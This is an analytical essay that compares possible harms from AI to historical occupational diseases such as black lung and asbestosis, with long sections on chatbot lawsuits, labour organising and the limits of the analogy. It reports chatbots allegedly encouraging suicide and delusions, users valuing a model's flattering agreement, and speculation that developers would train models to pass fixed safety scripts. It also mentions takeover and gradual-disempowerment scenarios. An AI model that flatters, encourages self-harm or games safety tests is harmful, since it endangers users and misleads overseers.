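Megan Garcia brought the first prominent chatbot case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following long conversations on Character.AI. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, and the Florida court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas without publishing the terms. Because the cases were settled, no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

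Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, two months before it settled. The lawsuits probably contributed. The law that California passed in October very likely did too, as did an inquiry into companion chatbots that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had opened in September.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards the same day, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported, and introduced parental controls a month later. California has since combined the Raine case with others over GPT-4o. By August 2026 the San Francisco judge overseeing the combined cases had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves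 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Most of these suits concern a death or a breakdown, so the harm has a date. A complaint that Paul Hebert filed in May 2026 is closer to an occupational disease claim. He alleges that ChatGPT caused him psychological harm over several months in 2025 and that OpenAI did not respond when he reported it, according to Tech Observer (2026). His case may test how willing a court is to recognize a gradual injury with no obvious final event.

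In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, using many of the arguments they had used against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims of safety. The examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, and damage to critical thinking. The last is the closest any of the suits comes to alleging loss of skill. The radiologist whose skill is fading could hardly sue, since she has no illness and has lost no wages.

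The FTC has been seeking evidence of the same kind. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An agency with subpoena power doesn't have to wait for an injured person to sue, which makes it better suited to harms that victims don't notice. But it can get only records that exist. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that poor documentation at AI companies makes liability hard to establish. The paper is mostly about catastrophes, but a company that never studied the effects of long conversations would likewise have no study like Project Mercury to hand over.

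Kierans and colleagues also point out that voluntary standards can matter in a negligence case, because American courts consider what precautions were reasonable, not only what was customary. In 1932 a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios, although most tugs had none. A company that ignored its industry's safety commitments might struggle to show that its conduct was reasonable.

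### Moderators and job applicants

Content moderators have already used Borel's strategy of suing a company other than their employer. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts as a contractor's employee, sued Facebook over the trauma she said the work had caused. Facebook was the contractor's client, so the bar on suing one's own employer was much less of an obstacle. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 current and former moderators, with at least $1,000 for each, and to change their tools, for example by muting videos by default. The case settled before any court had to decide how much of a moderator's distress came from the job.

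Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells hiring software, concerns applicants who never knew one another. Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none, and that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let him seek out other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim. In July she ordered Workday to identify employers that had used certain AI features. Neither order decided whether Workday's rankings of applicants were biased.

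Unlike someone suing over an illness, Mobley can rely on statistics about a whole group, as regulators do with the four-fifths rule. A relative risk of 1.2 could be enough to start such a case if the sample were large. Through discovery, the woman with sixty refusals could also learn which employers had used the same program, which she could not have found out alone.

| Case | Latest stage | Records it brought out | Change to the product |
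|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict, March 2026 | Internal Meta documents | None ordered by the jury |
| States v. Meta | Settled, August 2026 | None known from the settlement itself | Time limits, night blocks, age checks |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Settled, January 2026 | The boy's conversations | Chats for under-18s ended before the settlement |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Combined with other suits in California | The boy's conversations | Parental controls, a month after the suit |
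| Scola v. Facebook | Settled, 2020 | None known | New tools for moderators |
| Mobley v. Workday | Group claim allowed, May 2025 | Employers using certain features | None known |
| FTC demands | Subpoenas confirmed, October 2026 | Nothing public so far | None known |

Companies mostly changed their products soon after being sued or during settlement talks, rather than under a judge's order. This makes it hard to say how much any one case achieved, but it also means a suit can have an effect long before anyone proves causation.

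### Logs in place of memory

Borel had to reconstruct 33 years of asbestos exposure from memory, and no asbestos company could have said how many fibres he inhaled on a particular day, let alone when it had detected the danger. The Raines had every message between their son and ChatGPT. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts could be accurate, because they measure different things in the same log.

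In December 2026, a judge in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, refused to keep the attacker's ChatGPT conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI used the logs in its defence, saying that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times. The shooting was a sudden disaster, but the ruling could matter for slower harms.

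A chat log helps most with specific causation, and a court could weigh what the chatbot wrote even where the relative risk is below 2. General causation requires comparing many thousands of users, so the single log from one family's lawsuit doesn't help establish it.

When a company fails, its logs may also survive or disappear with it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because its computing bill far exceeded its income. The company named possible liabilities from lawsuits as a contributing cause. Johns-Manville was still making healthy profits when it went bankrupt facing a mass of claims, whereas Character.AI would probably have failed even without lawsuits.

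Two days later, dozens of state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to deal with child safety and the privacy of users' data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. At the average cost of an asbestos claim, the bid would cover about 330 people, even if other creditors got nothing.

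The company says that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer. That protects their privacy, but their conversations are also the best record of what the chatbot told them. If nobody preserves these conversations, someone who falls ill in 2030 and blames the chatbot will have to rely on memory, as Borel did.

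## Workers, unions and associations of the injured

Borel and his fellow insulators had convinced one another that asbestos dust dissolved in the lungs. People who share a hazard can all be wrong about it, but they can also notice an illness before any doctor or official does. Those who still have jobs can stop work until somebody acts, as coal miners in West Virginia did in February 1969.

### Three doctors and a strike

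Black lung is the miners' name for the scarring and breathlessness that come from inhaling coal dust. American doctors long called it "miner's asthma" and considered it a normal, harmless part of the job. Britain began to compensate miners for it in 1943. In the United States, three government studies between 1924 and 1945 did not lead to any recognition of the disease, according to *Black Lung Movement* in e-WV, West Virginia's online encyclopedia.

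From 1942, delegates to the conventions of the United Mine Workers of America asked their union to take up black lung, and its leaders ignored or sidetracked them. In 1968 the convention passed a series of resolutions on compensation. Barth notes that less than five weeks later the leaders signed a new three-year contract with better wages but nothing new on dust or safety. This may be partly because the union's welfare fund depended largely on a royalty on each ton of coal, and a shortage of revenue had already forced it to cut benefits.

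Three physicians took up the cause instead. Isadore Buff (a cardiologist), Donald Rasmussen (who worked at a coalfield hospital) and Hawey Wells toured West Virginia's mining towns. Buff brought a pair of lungs and told audiences that they all had black lung and would die of it. That was untrue, since in the early 1970s the disease affected about a third of miners with more than 25 years underground, as *A Scourge Returns* reports, and far fewer newer miners. But Buff was right that coal dust was disabling people, which much of his profession still denied.

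In December 1968 a small group of miners formed the Black Lung Association, with help from young volunteers in antipoverty programmes. It hired a lawyer to oversee the drafting of a bill extending workers' compensation to dust disease. On 18 February 1969, 282 men at one mine walked out over the issue, and within days the strike spread through the southern half of the state. The governor promised 2,000 protesters at the capitol a special session of the legislature, but they ignored the offer and went inside to lobby. When a committee produced a weak version of the bill, every coal miner in the state stopped work, more than 40,000 people. The legislature then passed a stronger bill, and most of the mines reopened in early March, after the governor signed it.

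The miners had shut down the state's coal industry and shown legislators how many men believed the dust was killing them, though they had proved nothing about dose or relative risk.

### The explosion at Farmington

On 20 November 1968, a few weeks before the association began, a coal mine exploded at Farmington, West Virginia, with 99 men underground. The search went on for ten days and led the evening news. Then the company sealed the mine with 78 men still inside. Another 231 American coal miners died on the job that year, and their deaths got far less coverage.

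Barth writes that there is little dispute that Farmington prompted Congress to act. Senate hearings opened within three months, but the early bills did not mention compensation for sick miners. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia senator, raised compensation on the Senate floor in September 1969, and that month the Senate adopted an amendment on it by 91 votes to none. The Coal Mine Health and Safety Act became law on 30 December. It limited coal dust to 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, falling to 2 in 1973, and paid benefits to miners disabled by black lung and to the widows of miners killed by the disease.

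The political scientist Charles Noble, in *Liberalism at Work*, gives more of the credit to the miners, whose movement threatened to spread to other states. For comparison, an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners in December 1951, when no movement was campaigning over black lung. Congress responded by making a safety code compulsory in all but the smallest mines, but the law was meant to prevent large accidents and did little about dust. The Farmington explosion killed fewer miners, yet the safety law that followed included a dust limit and a compensation scheme. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1969 Washington was also much more willing to create social programmes. Still, the Farmington explosion probably explains why Congress passed a mining law that year, and the miners' strike probably explains why the law covered disease.

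The strike also left the union's leaders with rivals among their own members and in need of a victory, so they helped Byrd draft his proposal. Noble describes something similar in the steelworkers' union, whose president took up health and safety around the time a little-known challenger won more than 40 percent of the vote against him. Both unions had neglected occupational disease until their leaders faced opposition from within.

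Congress badly underestimated how many people were ill. The bill's Senate sponsor expected 50,000 claimants, and another senator was certain that the cost would never exceed $120 million a year. Congressman John Dent, another supporter, said that giving every miner $5,000 would cost less than $180 million. For the roughly 124,500 men then mining soft coal, it would have cost $623 million. In the 1970s the programme's cost approached $1 billion a year. Smith (2020), in *Digging Our Own Graves*, estimates that about half a million miners and widows have received benefits. Barth thinks the bill benefited from looking cheap, so an accurate count of the sick might have prevented it from passing.

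Smith, who worked for the Black Lung Association in the early 1970s, argues that the miners' hardest fight was with doctors over what counted as black lung. Many doctors accepted only scarring that showed on an X-ray, and blamed cigarettes when a miner with clear X-rays could not climb the stairs. The miners thought any lung disease caused by the work should count. In 1972 they won rules under which officials presumed that a disabled miner with fifteen years underground had black lung, whatever his X-ray showed. These miners no longer had to prove specific causation, meaning that the work had caused their own illness, a requirement that defeats many individual claims. The Reagan administration ended the presumption for new claims in 1982, and Congress restored it in 2010.

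### The disease comes back

| Miners with 25 years or more underground | United States | Central Appalachia |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | about 33% | – |
| Late 1990s | about 5% | 7% |
| Reported in 2018 | over 10% | 20.6% |
| Reported in 2026 | – | 32.5% |

The dust limit seemed to have almost ended black lung by the 1990s. In the latest NIOSH figures for Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia, 91 of 280 working miners who were X-rayed had the disease, according to Michigan Public's *Black lung rates in Appalachia are high as the 1970s* (2026). With so few people, the true share could be between about 27 and 38 percent, but even 27 percent is well above the 2018 figure. The screening is voluntary, so miners who are short of breath may be more likely to come, or more likely to stay away if they fear for their jobs. Diagnoses at clinics also suggest a rise, however. One group of clinics in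 south-western Virginia diagnosed 2,400 new cases in five years. Mazurek, Dodd and colleagues, in *Coal Workers' Pneumoconiosis–Associated Deaths*, counted 1,754 deaths associated with the disease from 2020 to 2023.

The new cases are often severe, and some of the patients are in their thirties. Most researchers blame silica. Appalachia's thick coal seams are gone, so miners cut through rock to reach thin ones, and the rock contains quartz, whose dust is about twenty times as toxic as coal dust. In *Who Pays the Price?*, a report for groups that campaign for miners, Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline (2026) also blame longer hours, smaller mines and improper dust sampling. Smith adds the decline of the union, which was once strong in southern West Virginia, where miners now have no union. These explanations fit together, because miners without a union are less able to refuse to cut rock in heavy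 dust.

The National Mining Association, the industry's trade group, replies that the cases reflect exposures from years or decades ago. Turner Brothers made a similar argument about its asbestos factory. The association also notes that 97 percent of silica samples met the legal limit last year. Reporters who analysed the same government data found more than 5,000 samples above the limit since 2014.

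NIOSH recommended a tighter silica limit for coal mines in 1974, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) did not adopt one until April 2024. The rule halved the limit to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air and, for the first time, made operators subject to penalties for exceeding the silica limit itself. Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court suspended the rule in April 2025, days before it was to take effect for coal. On 10 November 2026 MSHA proposed a revised version. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026) reports that the limit would stay at 50 micrograms, while the rules on monitoring, medical checks and compliance would change.

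The mining industry accepts the limit, so the dispute is mainly over measurement and enforcement. According to *Trump-Vance admin's proposed silica dust rule decimates black lung protections* (Radmacher, 2026), a press release from the campaign group Appalachian Voices, the proposal adds a 21 percent margin for error, which would in effect raise the limit to about 60. Only samples that MSHA's own staff collect would count as evidence, and the agency has lost staff and money. MSHA says the changes will protect miners better. The union now leads the protest. In August it demanded that the government enforce the 2024 rule at once (Coyne, 2026, *UMWA calls for 'immediate' enforcement of silica rule*), but it can no longer shut down the coalfields where the disease is worst.

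### Men who were not having children

The miners made officials take notice of a disease that some doctors already knew about, but workers at a chemical plant in Lathrop, California, discovered a new one. In 1977 men who made pesticides there for Occidental noticed that few of them were fathering children. Two filmmakers shooting a documentary on dangerous work helped arrange sperm tests for a handful of the men, whose counts were very low or zero. Donald Whorton, a physician with a labour health programme at Berkeley, then examined the men in the department. Of the 25 who had not had vasectomies, 14 had few sperm or none, and those who had worked there longest were the worst affected.

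The cause was DBCP, a chemical that kills worms in soil. In 1961 Theodore Torkelson of Dow Chemical helped to show that DBCP shrank rats' testicles, but nobody tested the men who made it until 1977. OSHA issued an emergency limit that September, about two months after the first tests of the men, and a permanent limit of 1 part per billion the following March.

Infertility is common, so a doctor would have learned nothing from a single case. But if one couple in eight has trouble conceiving, the chance that five men out of five will is about 1 in 33,000. The men could notice the pattern because they worked together and were willing to talk about something most couples keep private. Anthony Mazzocchi, a vice-president of their union, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, had spent a decade telling members about chemical hazards. The discovery mainly protected workers like them. The American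 company Standard Fruit kept using DBCP on its Costa Rican banana plantations after the United States set its limit, and thousands of plantation workers in Central America later sued over sterility.

### Retired mill workers

Buff also helped to publicise the danger of cotton dust, and in 1975 organisers in the Carolinas adopted the miners' model. Few southern textile mills had a union, so the organisers recruited retired and disabled workers, whom the mills could no longer sack. Several thousand of them joined the Brown Lung Association, which ran breathing-test clinics, helped people to claim compensation, and took members to OSHA's 1977 hearings on cotton dust.

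The clinics couldn't show how common brown lung was, because people who come to a free breathing test are usually short of breath. But the survey behind OSHA's limit covered only people still at work, so it missed the association's members. Their testimony put pressure on officials and also supplied evidence that the survey lacked.

The Brown Lung Association faded in the early 1980s, not long after OSHA won its cotton dust case. It had depended on grants from churches and government, which ran out, and its members were old and sick. Its retired mill workers could only vote and tell their stories, while the Black Lung Association had working miners who could strike.

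### Moderators and data labellers

Among the people AI may be harming slowly, content moderators and data labellers have come closest to repeating this history. In Nairobi, 185 former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and the contractors it used. According to a report their lawyers filed in December 2024, Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined 144 of them and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140, with most cases severe.

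There was no comparison group, and everyone he examined stood to gain from a diagnosis. Many were migrants, some from countries at war, and all had lost their jobs. But selection alone can't account for the result. The office employed about 260 moderators when the contractor closed it. Even if no one without a diagnosis had PTSD, more than half of the workforce did. The weak point is the diagnosis, which depends on what patients say, as did the evidence of breathlessness in miners with clear X-rays.

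The American manual of psychiatric disorders recognizes PTSD caused by images on a screen only when viewing them is part of someone's job, so a moderator can qualify but a teenager who comes across the same video in her feed can't. Courts are beginning to accept the link with work. In January 2024 a court in Barcelona ruled that a moderator's mental illness was a work injury. Legislators could go further and adopt a presumption like the miners', so that a moderator with, say, a year in the job would not have to prove the cause. Some American states already do this for police officers and firefighters with PTSD.

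In April 2025, unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines launched a global alliance of content moderators in Nairobi. They want limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, and counselling that continues after moderators leave the job. The alliance can press Meta and TikTok in many places at once, which a single local union can't do.

Content moderators lack two advantages that the miners and the men at Lathrop had. Contractors commonly make moderators sign confidentiality agreements, so a moderator who can't sleep may not feel free to tell anyone why, which makes a pattern like the one at Lathrop harder to notice. Companies can also move moderation work elsewhere, which they can't do with a coal seam. Meta shifted its African work to another contractor after the trouble in Nairobi. In August 2025, about a week before staff in London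 were due to vote on union recognition, TikTok announced plans to cut several hundred moderation jobs there. It said it was reorganising and relying more on AI.

Data labellers, who prepare the examples from which AI systems learn, are even more scattered. Many work at home through online platforms and never meet a colleague. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues began publishing in 2024, labellers and moderators in several countries investigated and reported on their own workplaces. The reports describe anxiety, low pay and sudden dismissal in detail, but they can't show how many labellers are ill. In January 2025 contractors sued Scale AI, an American data company, alleging that it had made them work with disturbing material without adequate protection. A union clinic that tested several hundred labellers, as the Brown Lung Association tested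 mill workers, would be a fairly cheap next step.

### Software that sets the pace

The data on warehouse workers are better because American employers must log injuries. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, used those logs to compare Amazon with other warehouse companies. In 2021 Amazon had 6.8 serious injuries per 100 workers and the other companies had 3.3, a relative risk of about 2. Amazon says it records injuries more carefully than its rivals do, and its warehouses may also handle different goods, so the software's share of the excess is uncertain.

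Company documents provide more direct evidence. In December 2024, the staff of a Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders published a report based on interviews with more than 130 Amazon workers and on the company's internal studies. One study linked the pace of work to injuries, and another estimated that a worker picking items should make no more than about 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift. Amazon said that the committee had relied on outdated documents and that the analysis linking pace to injury was wrong. Even so, Amazon's own estimate is the closest anyone has come to proposing an exposure limit for algorithmic management.

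Since 2022, California has required warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and has banned quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million over two warehouses, and Amazon appealed. The Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a local non-profit, helped with the investigation, doing much the same work as the Black Lung Association in an industry where unions are weak. New York has gone further since June 2025 by requiring large warehouse employers to run programmes to prevent strain injuries, which revives part of the federal ergonomics rule that Congress cancelled.

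A strong union can bargain over the software directly. The Teamsters' 2023 contract with the delivery company UPS bars cameras that film drivers in their cabs. For couriers who work through apps, an EU directive requires platforms to assess the risks that automated systems pose to workers' health, including psychological strain, and forbids them to dismiss anyone by algorithm alone. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

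### Contracts, works councils and a veto

The best-known union agreements on AI came from Hollywood. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given was generated by it. Actors struck for 118 days and won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. These clauses protect jobs and pay more than they protect health, but the writers' right to refuse AI is one of the few rules anywhere that protect a skill. A radiologist with a similar clause could insist on reading some scans without AI. These contracts also expire after about three years, so unions can update them much faster than OSHA can update a standard, though employers can also use each renewal to weaken them.

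German workers can influence the technology used at work without going on strike. Employers must get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can also call in an expert at the employer's expense. In January 2024, a Hamburg court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer had no access to the data and so could not monitor anyone. The law is mainly about surveillance, so whether ChatGPT might erode workers' skills was not at issue.

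American unions have turned to state legislatures for similar rights. In 2025 California's labour federation backed a "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers and required them to tell workers about its use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October, arguing that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools. The miners in 1969 also faced a reluctant governor, but they could keep the mines shut until he signed.

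### Parents, users and job applicants

Customers harmed by AI have no union to pressure. Bereaved parents have come closest to filling the Black Lung Association's role. Like the miners, they organised outside the established institutions and relied on personal testimony. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified about their sons' deaths at a Senate hearing in September 2025. Garcia also campaigned for California's law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed a year after she sued. Because they cannot strike, parents have depended on lawsuits and public sympathy.

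Their campaigns have mostly produced protections for children, because the most visible victims were children. No group represents adults who withdraw from their relatives, such as the man who stopped ringing his sister. The closest is the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, started in 2025 after a relative's breakdown. It runs support groups and had collected about 300 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots by late that year. Like the mill workers' clinics, it attracts people who already believe they have been harmed, so its files can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. They could still help a psychiatrist look for common features, as Whorton did at Lathrop, especially if members shared their chat logs.

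Some chatbot users have organised to keep the exposure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it to paying customers within days. Miners wanted to keep their jobs with less dust, whereas many of these users valued the warmth and agreement that critics thought dangerous.

Job applicants have no group to represent them. Unions represent people who have been hired, and people stop being applicants once they find work, which leaves little time to build an association. Applicants also cannot find out who else the software rejected. The lawsuit against Workday may help a little, because rejected applicants can now find one another through it.

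## Where the comparison with AI fails

Cohort studies, exposure limits and black lung benefits all grew out of hazards that an inspector could collect in a filter or flask. Applying the same methods to AI assumes that it resembles those hazards in relevant ways, and a few writers have argued that it does.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compared AI to asbestos at a medical conference in 2019. He said it was everywhere although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that it might have hidden ill effects that people would regret once it was too hard to remove, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Will artificial intelligence replace doctors?* (2019). In the Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020), he made the comparison again about software that reads images. MIT students had altered a few pixels in a picture of a cat, and Google's software then identified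 it as guacamole with complete certainty. Zittrain worried more about hidden faults in useful systems than about slow illness.

The writer Cory Doctorow used the same image in 2025 to express a different worry. He called AI "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our society", quoted in Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse*. He expects companies to replace workers with software that can't do their jobs, and he thinks that when the software is switched off, nobody will be left who can do those jobs. This resembles the case of the radiologist who loses her skill, but across a whole workforce.

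*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the fullest version of the comparison. "Forever chemicals" are PFAS, long-lasting compounds used in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay argues that chemical regulators have spent fifty years on the problems AI officials now face: immature measurements, harms that accumulate, and companies that hold the evidence.

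The author concludes that whoever sets the default assumptions largely controls the conclusions. A senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency recently told staff to stop using the programme that had assessed the dangers of chemicals for nearly forty years, and gave the work to the agency's policy offices. An AI developer has even more control because it can choose the test that shows its own model is fit for release.

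The author proposes adopting the Red Book's separation of risk assessment from decisions about risk. For chatbots, an independent laboratory might estimate how many users a given rate of bad replies would harm, and an official would then have to say publicly how many is too many. At present the company usually makes both the estimate and the decision. The author admits that better measurement won't end the argument. In the 1970s and 1980s, Ralph Nader thought risk assessment merely restated a political fight in technical language and gave officials a permanent reason to wait.

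The essay mentions two ways AI differs from chemicals: models keep changing, and restricting them may restrict speech. There are at least three more.

### The product keeps changing

A chatbot may run on several different models in a year under one name. OpenAI, for example, withdrew one version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Such changes are a problem for cohort studies and for any exposure limit based on them.

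Records of which model each person used could let researchers detect some harms with much smaller studies. Suppose a company releases four versions in a year, each in use for three months. One raises the risk of a breakdown by 80 percent and the others do no harm. Over the whole year the relative risk is 1.2, and by the rough formula for cohort studies researchers would need about 215 expected cases to detect it. If they look only at the months when the harmful version was in use, the relative risk is 1.8 and about 17 expected cases are enough. A group with 17 expected cases in three months would have about 68 over the year, so the study could be less than a third as large. But this works only if people fall ill soon after using the harmful version. If someone became dependent gradually over two years, while using eight different models, nobody could attribute the dependence to any one of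 them.

Regulators could also set rules for behaviour instead of versions, as with crash tests for cars. Every new model would have to go through the same scripted conversations, for example with a user who believes his neighbours are spying on him. Developers would probably train their models to pass, so the testers would have to keep changing the scripts.

Constant change also lets a company correct a model in days, while asbestos installed in the 1960s is still in the walls. Zittrain's fear that AI will be too hard to remove applies better to the habits people form around it. A hospital can switch off its software in an afternoon, but it can't quickly replace radiologists who never learned to work without it.

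### Words as the hazard

In the United States, words are harder to regulate than workplace chemicals because the First Amendment protects free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The justices found that the state's psychological studies showed at best a correlation and small effects, and they wanted proof that the games caused harm. When OSHA regulates a chemical such as benzene, it can rely on cautious assumptions if the evidence is incomplete.

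Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case, declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage. The parties settled before a higher court could consider the question.

This difference weakens exposure limits more than any other method borrowed from the workplace. Companies may also challenge rules about testing and reporting, but those are easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot may say. Lawsuits can avoid part of the problem, because a company can agree in a settlement to time limits that a court might strike down if they were law. The difference hardly matters in hiring, because an employer whose software screens out women has made an employment decision and can't defend it as an opinion.

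### Benefits to the person exposed

Asbestos protected many people from fire, but the insulators who breathed it gained little except their wages. A chatbot user may get both harm and benefit from the same conversation. In that case, the rule that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable makes little sense, because the best amount may not be zero.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a year. Fifty recover from a depression that would otherwise have continued, and ten others become seriously ill. Under the test from the benzene case, OSHA would probably find ten serious illnesses in a year alarming, while a drug regulator might approve the product with a warning.

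Drug regulation is therefore a better model than workplace regulation for this kind of product. Before selling a drug, a company has to show that its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular condition. A therapy chatbot like the one tested at Dartmouth could plausibly meet that standard. A companion app sold as entertainment would have no condition to treat, so its maker would struggle to identify the benefit.

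### No mark in the body

A pathologist can find asbestos fibres in a man's lungs decades after he last handled the material, and a laboratory can measure lead in blood, but nothing in the body distinguishes a person whom a chatbot made depressed from anyone else with depression. This makes cases harder to register, because a laboratory can't report them, and makes it harder for victims to win lawsuits in which they have to prove specific causation.

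Researchers identified byssinosis from mill workers' symptoms and breathing tests, without a physical trace like the asbestos fibres in insulators' lungs. Testing doctors without the software can similarly reveal a loss of skill. Chat logs can partly make up for the missing trace but, unlike the fibres, they last only as long as the company keeps them.

### Moving to another product

A mine that meets its dust limit protects its miners because they breathe only that mine's dust. But a chatbot user who reaches one app's limit can switch to a rival app or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

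A limit can do more good than harm even if many users switch to an unregulated product. Suppose heavy use of a popular chatbot carries a relative risk of 1.2, and a new rule makes it harmless, but some heavy users leave for an unregulated product with a relative risk of 1.5. The rule does more good than harm as long as fewer than 40 percent of them leave. A regulator would need to estimate both the share who leave and the risk of the unregulated product, and the risk is hard to estimate because the product may keep no records.

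Substitution is a smaller problem where an employer controls the exposure. A rule about hiring bias covers whichever program the employer buys, and a content moderator can't choose a different set of videos. Contractors can still move moderation work abroad, much as Standard Fruit kept spraying DBCP in Costa Rica after the United States limited its use.

| | Chatbot users | Job applicants | Doctors losing skill | Moderators and warehouse workers |
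|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product keeps changing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less important than the videos or the pace |
| Rules may restrict speech | Yes | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| The exposed person benefits | Often | Rarely | Partly | Mainly through wages |
| No mark in the body | Yes | No illness to look for | Yes, but a test shows the loss | Yes for trauma, less so for strain injuries |
| Easy to switch products | Yes | No | Rarely | No, but the employer can move the work |

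The comparison with asbestos is weakest for harms from chatbots and strongest for harms to people who moderate content or work at a pace that software sets.

### Harms without a victim

In all four cases there is a person to examine, even if nobody has found her yet. Other possible harms fall on institutions or on shared knowledge. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, programmers began asking it their questions instead of posting them on Stack Overflow, a public website where volunteers answer them. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where few people could use ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was then little help. The programmers who asked ChatGPT probably got quick answers, but a programmer who searches in 2030 and finds nothing can't know that someone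 would otherwise have posted the solution.

Some researchers think that losses of this kind could add up to a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or permanent collapse. The decisive route is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In the accumulative route, smaller harms weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a modest shock brings them down, much as individually trivial emissions add up to climate change.

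Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networks through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people without work are easier to manipulate, and a public that trusts nothing can't agree on a response. She says there is a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible, but doesn't try to locate it. A dose-response curve needs many subjects at different doses, but here the only subject is society as a whole.

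Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their institutions without any collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without people. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also need its citizens less, as governments that live on oil revenue do now.

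On this view, the usual remedies might make this worse. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs, they would depend on it entirely just as it stopped depending on them. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, and the economy might grow quickly throughout.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice that they are losing out, and they organise, strike and vote, so open conflict and sharp reversals are more likely than a smooth decline. The parents, moderators and writers who have already won changes support him to some extent. But most of them were fighting over a particular death, illness or job. It is less clear that anyone would march because laws had become too complicated for citizens to follow. Kulveit and colleagues would add that companies made rich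 by AI could use their money to shape laws and public opinion.

### The evidence for a loss of influence

The economic evidence so far is mostly against the theory. Kapoor and Narayanan note that American growth has been about average, unemployment is below 5 percent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked vulnerable. That doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who predicted that the early stages could look prosperous. But a theory that fits both good and bad economic news is hard to test. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would be better evidence, because the share has been stable for so long.

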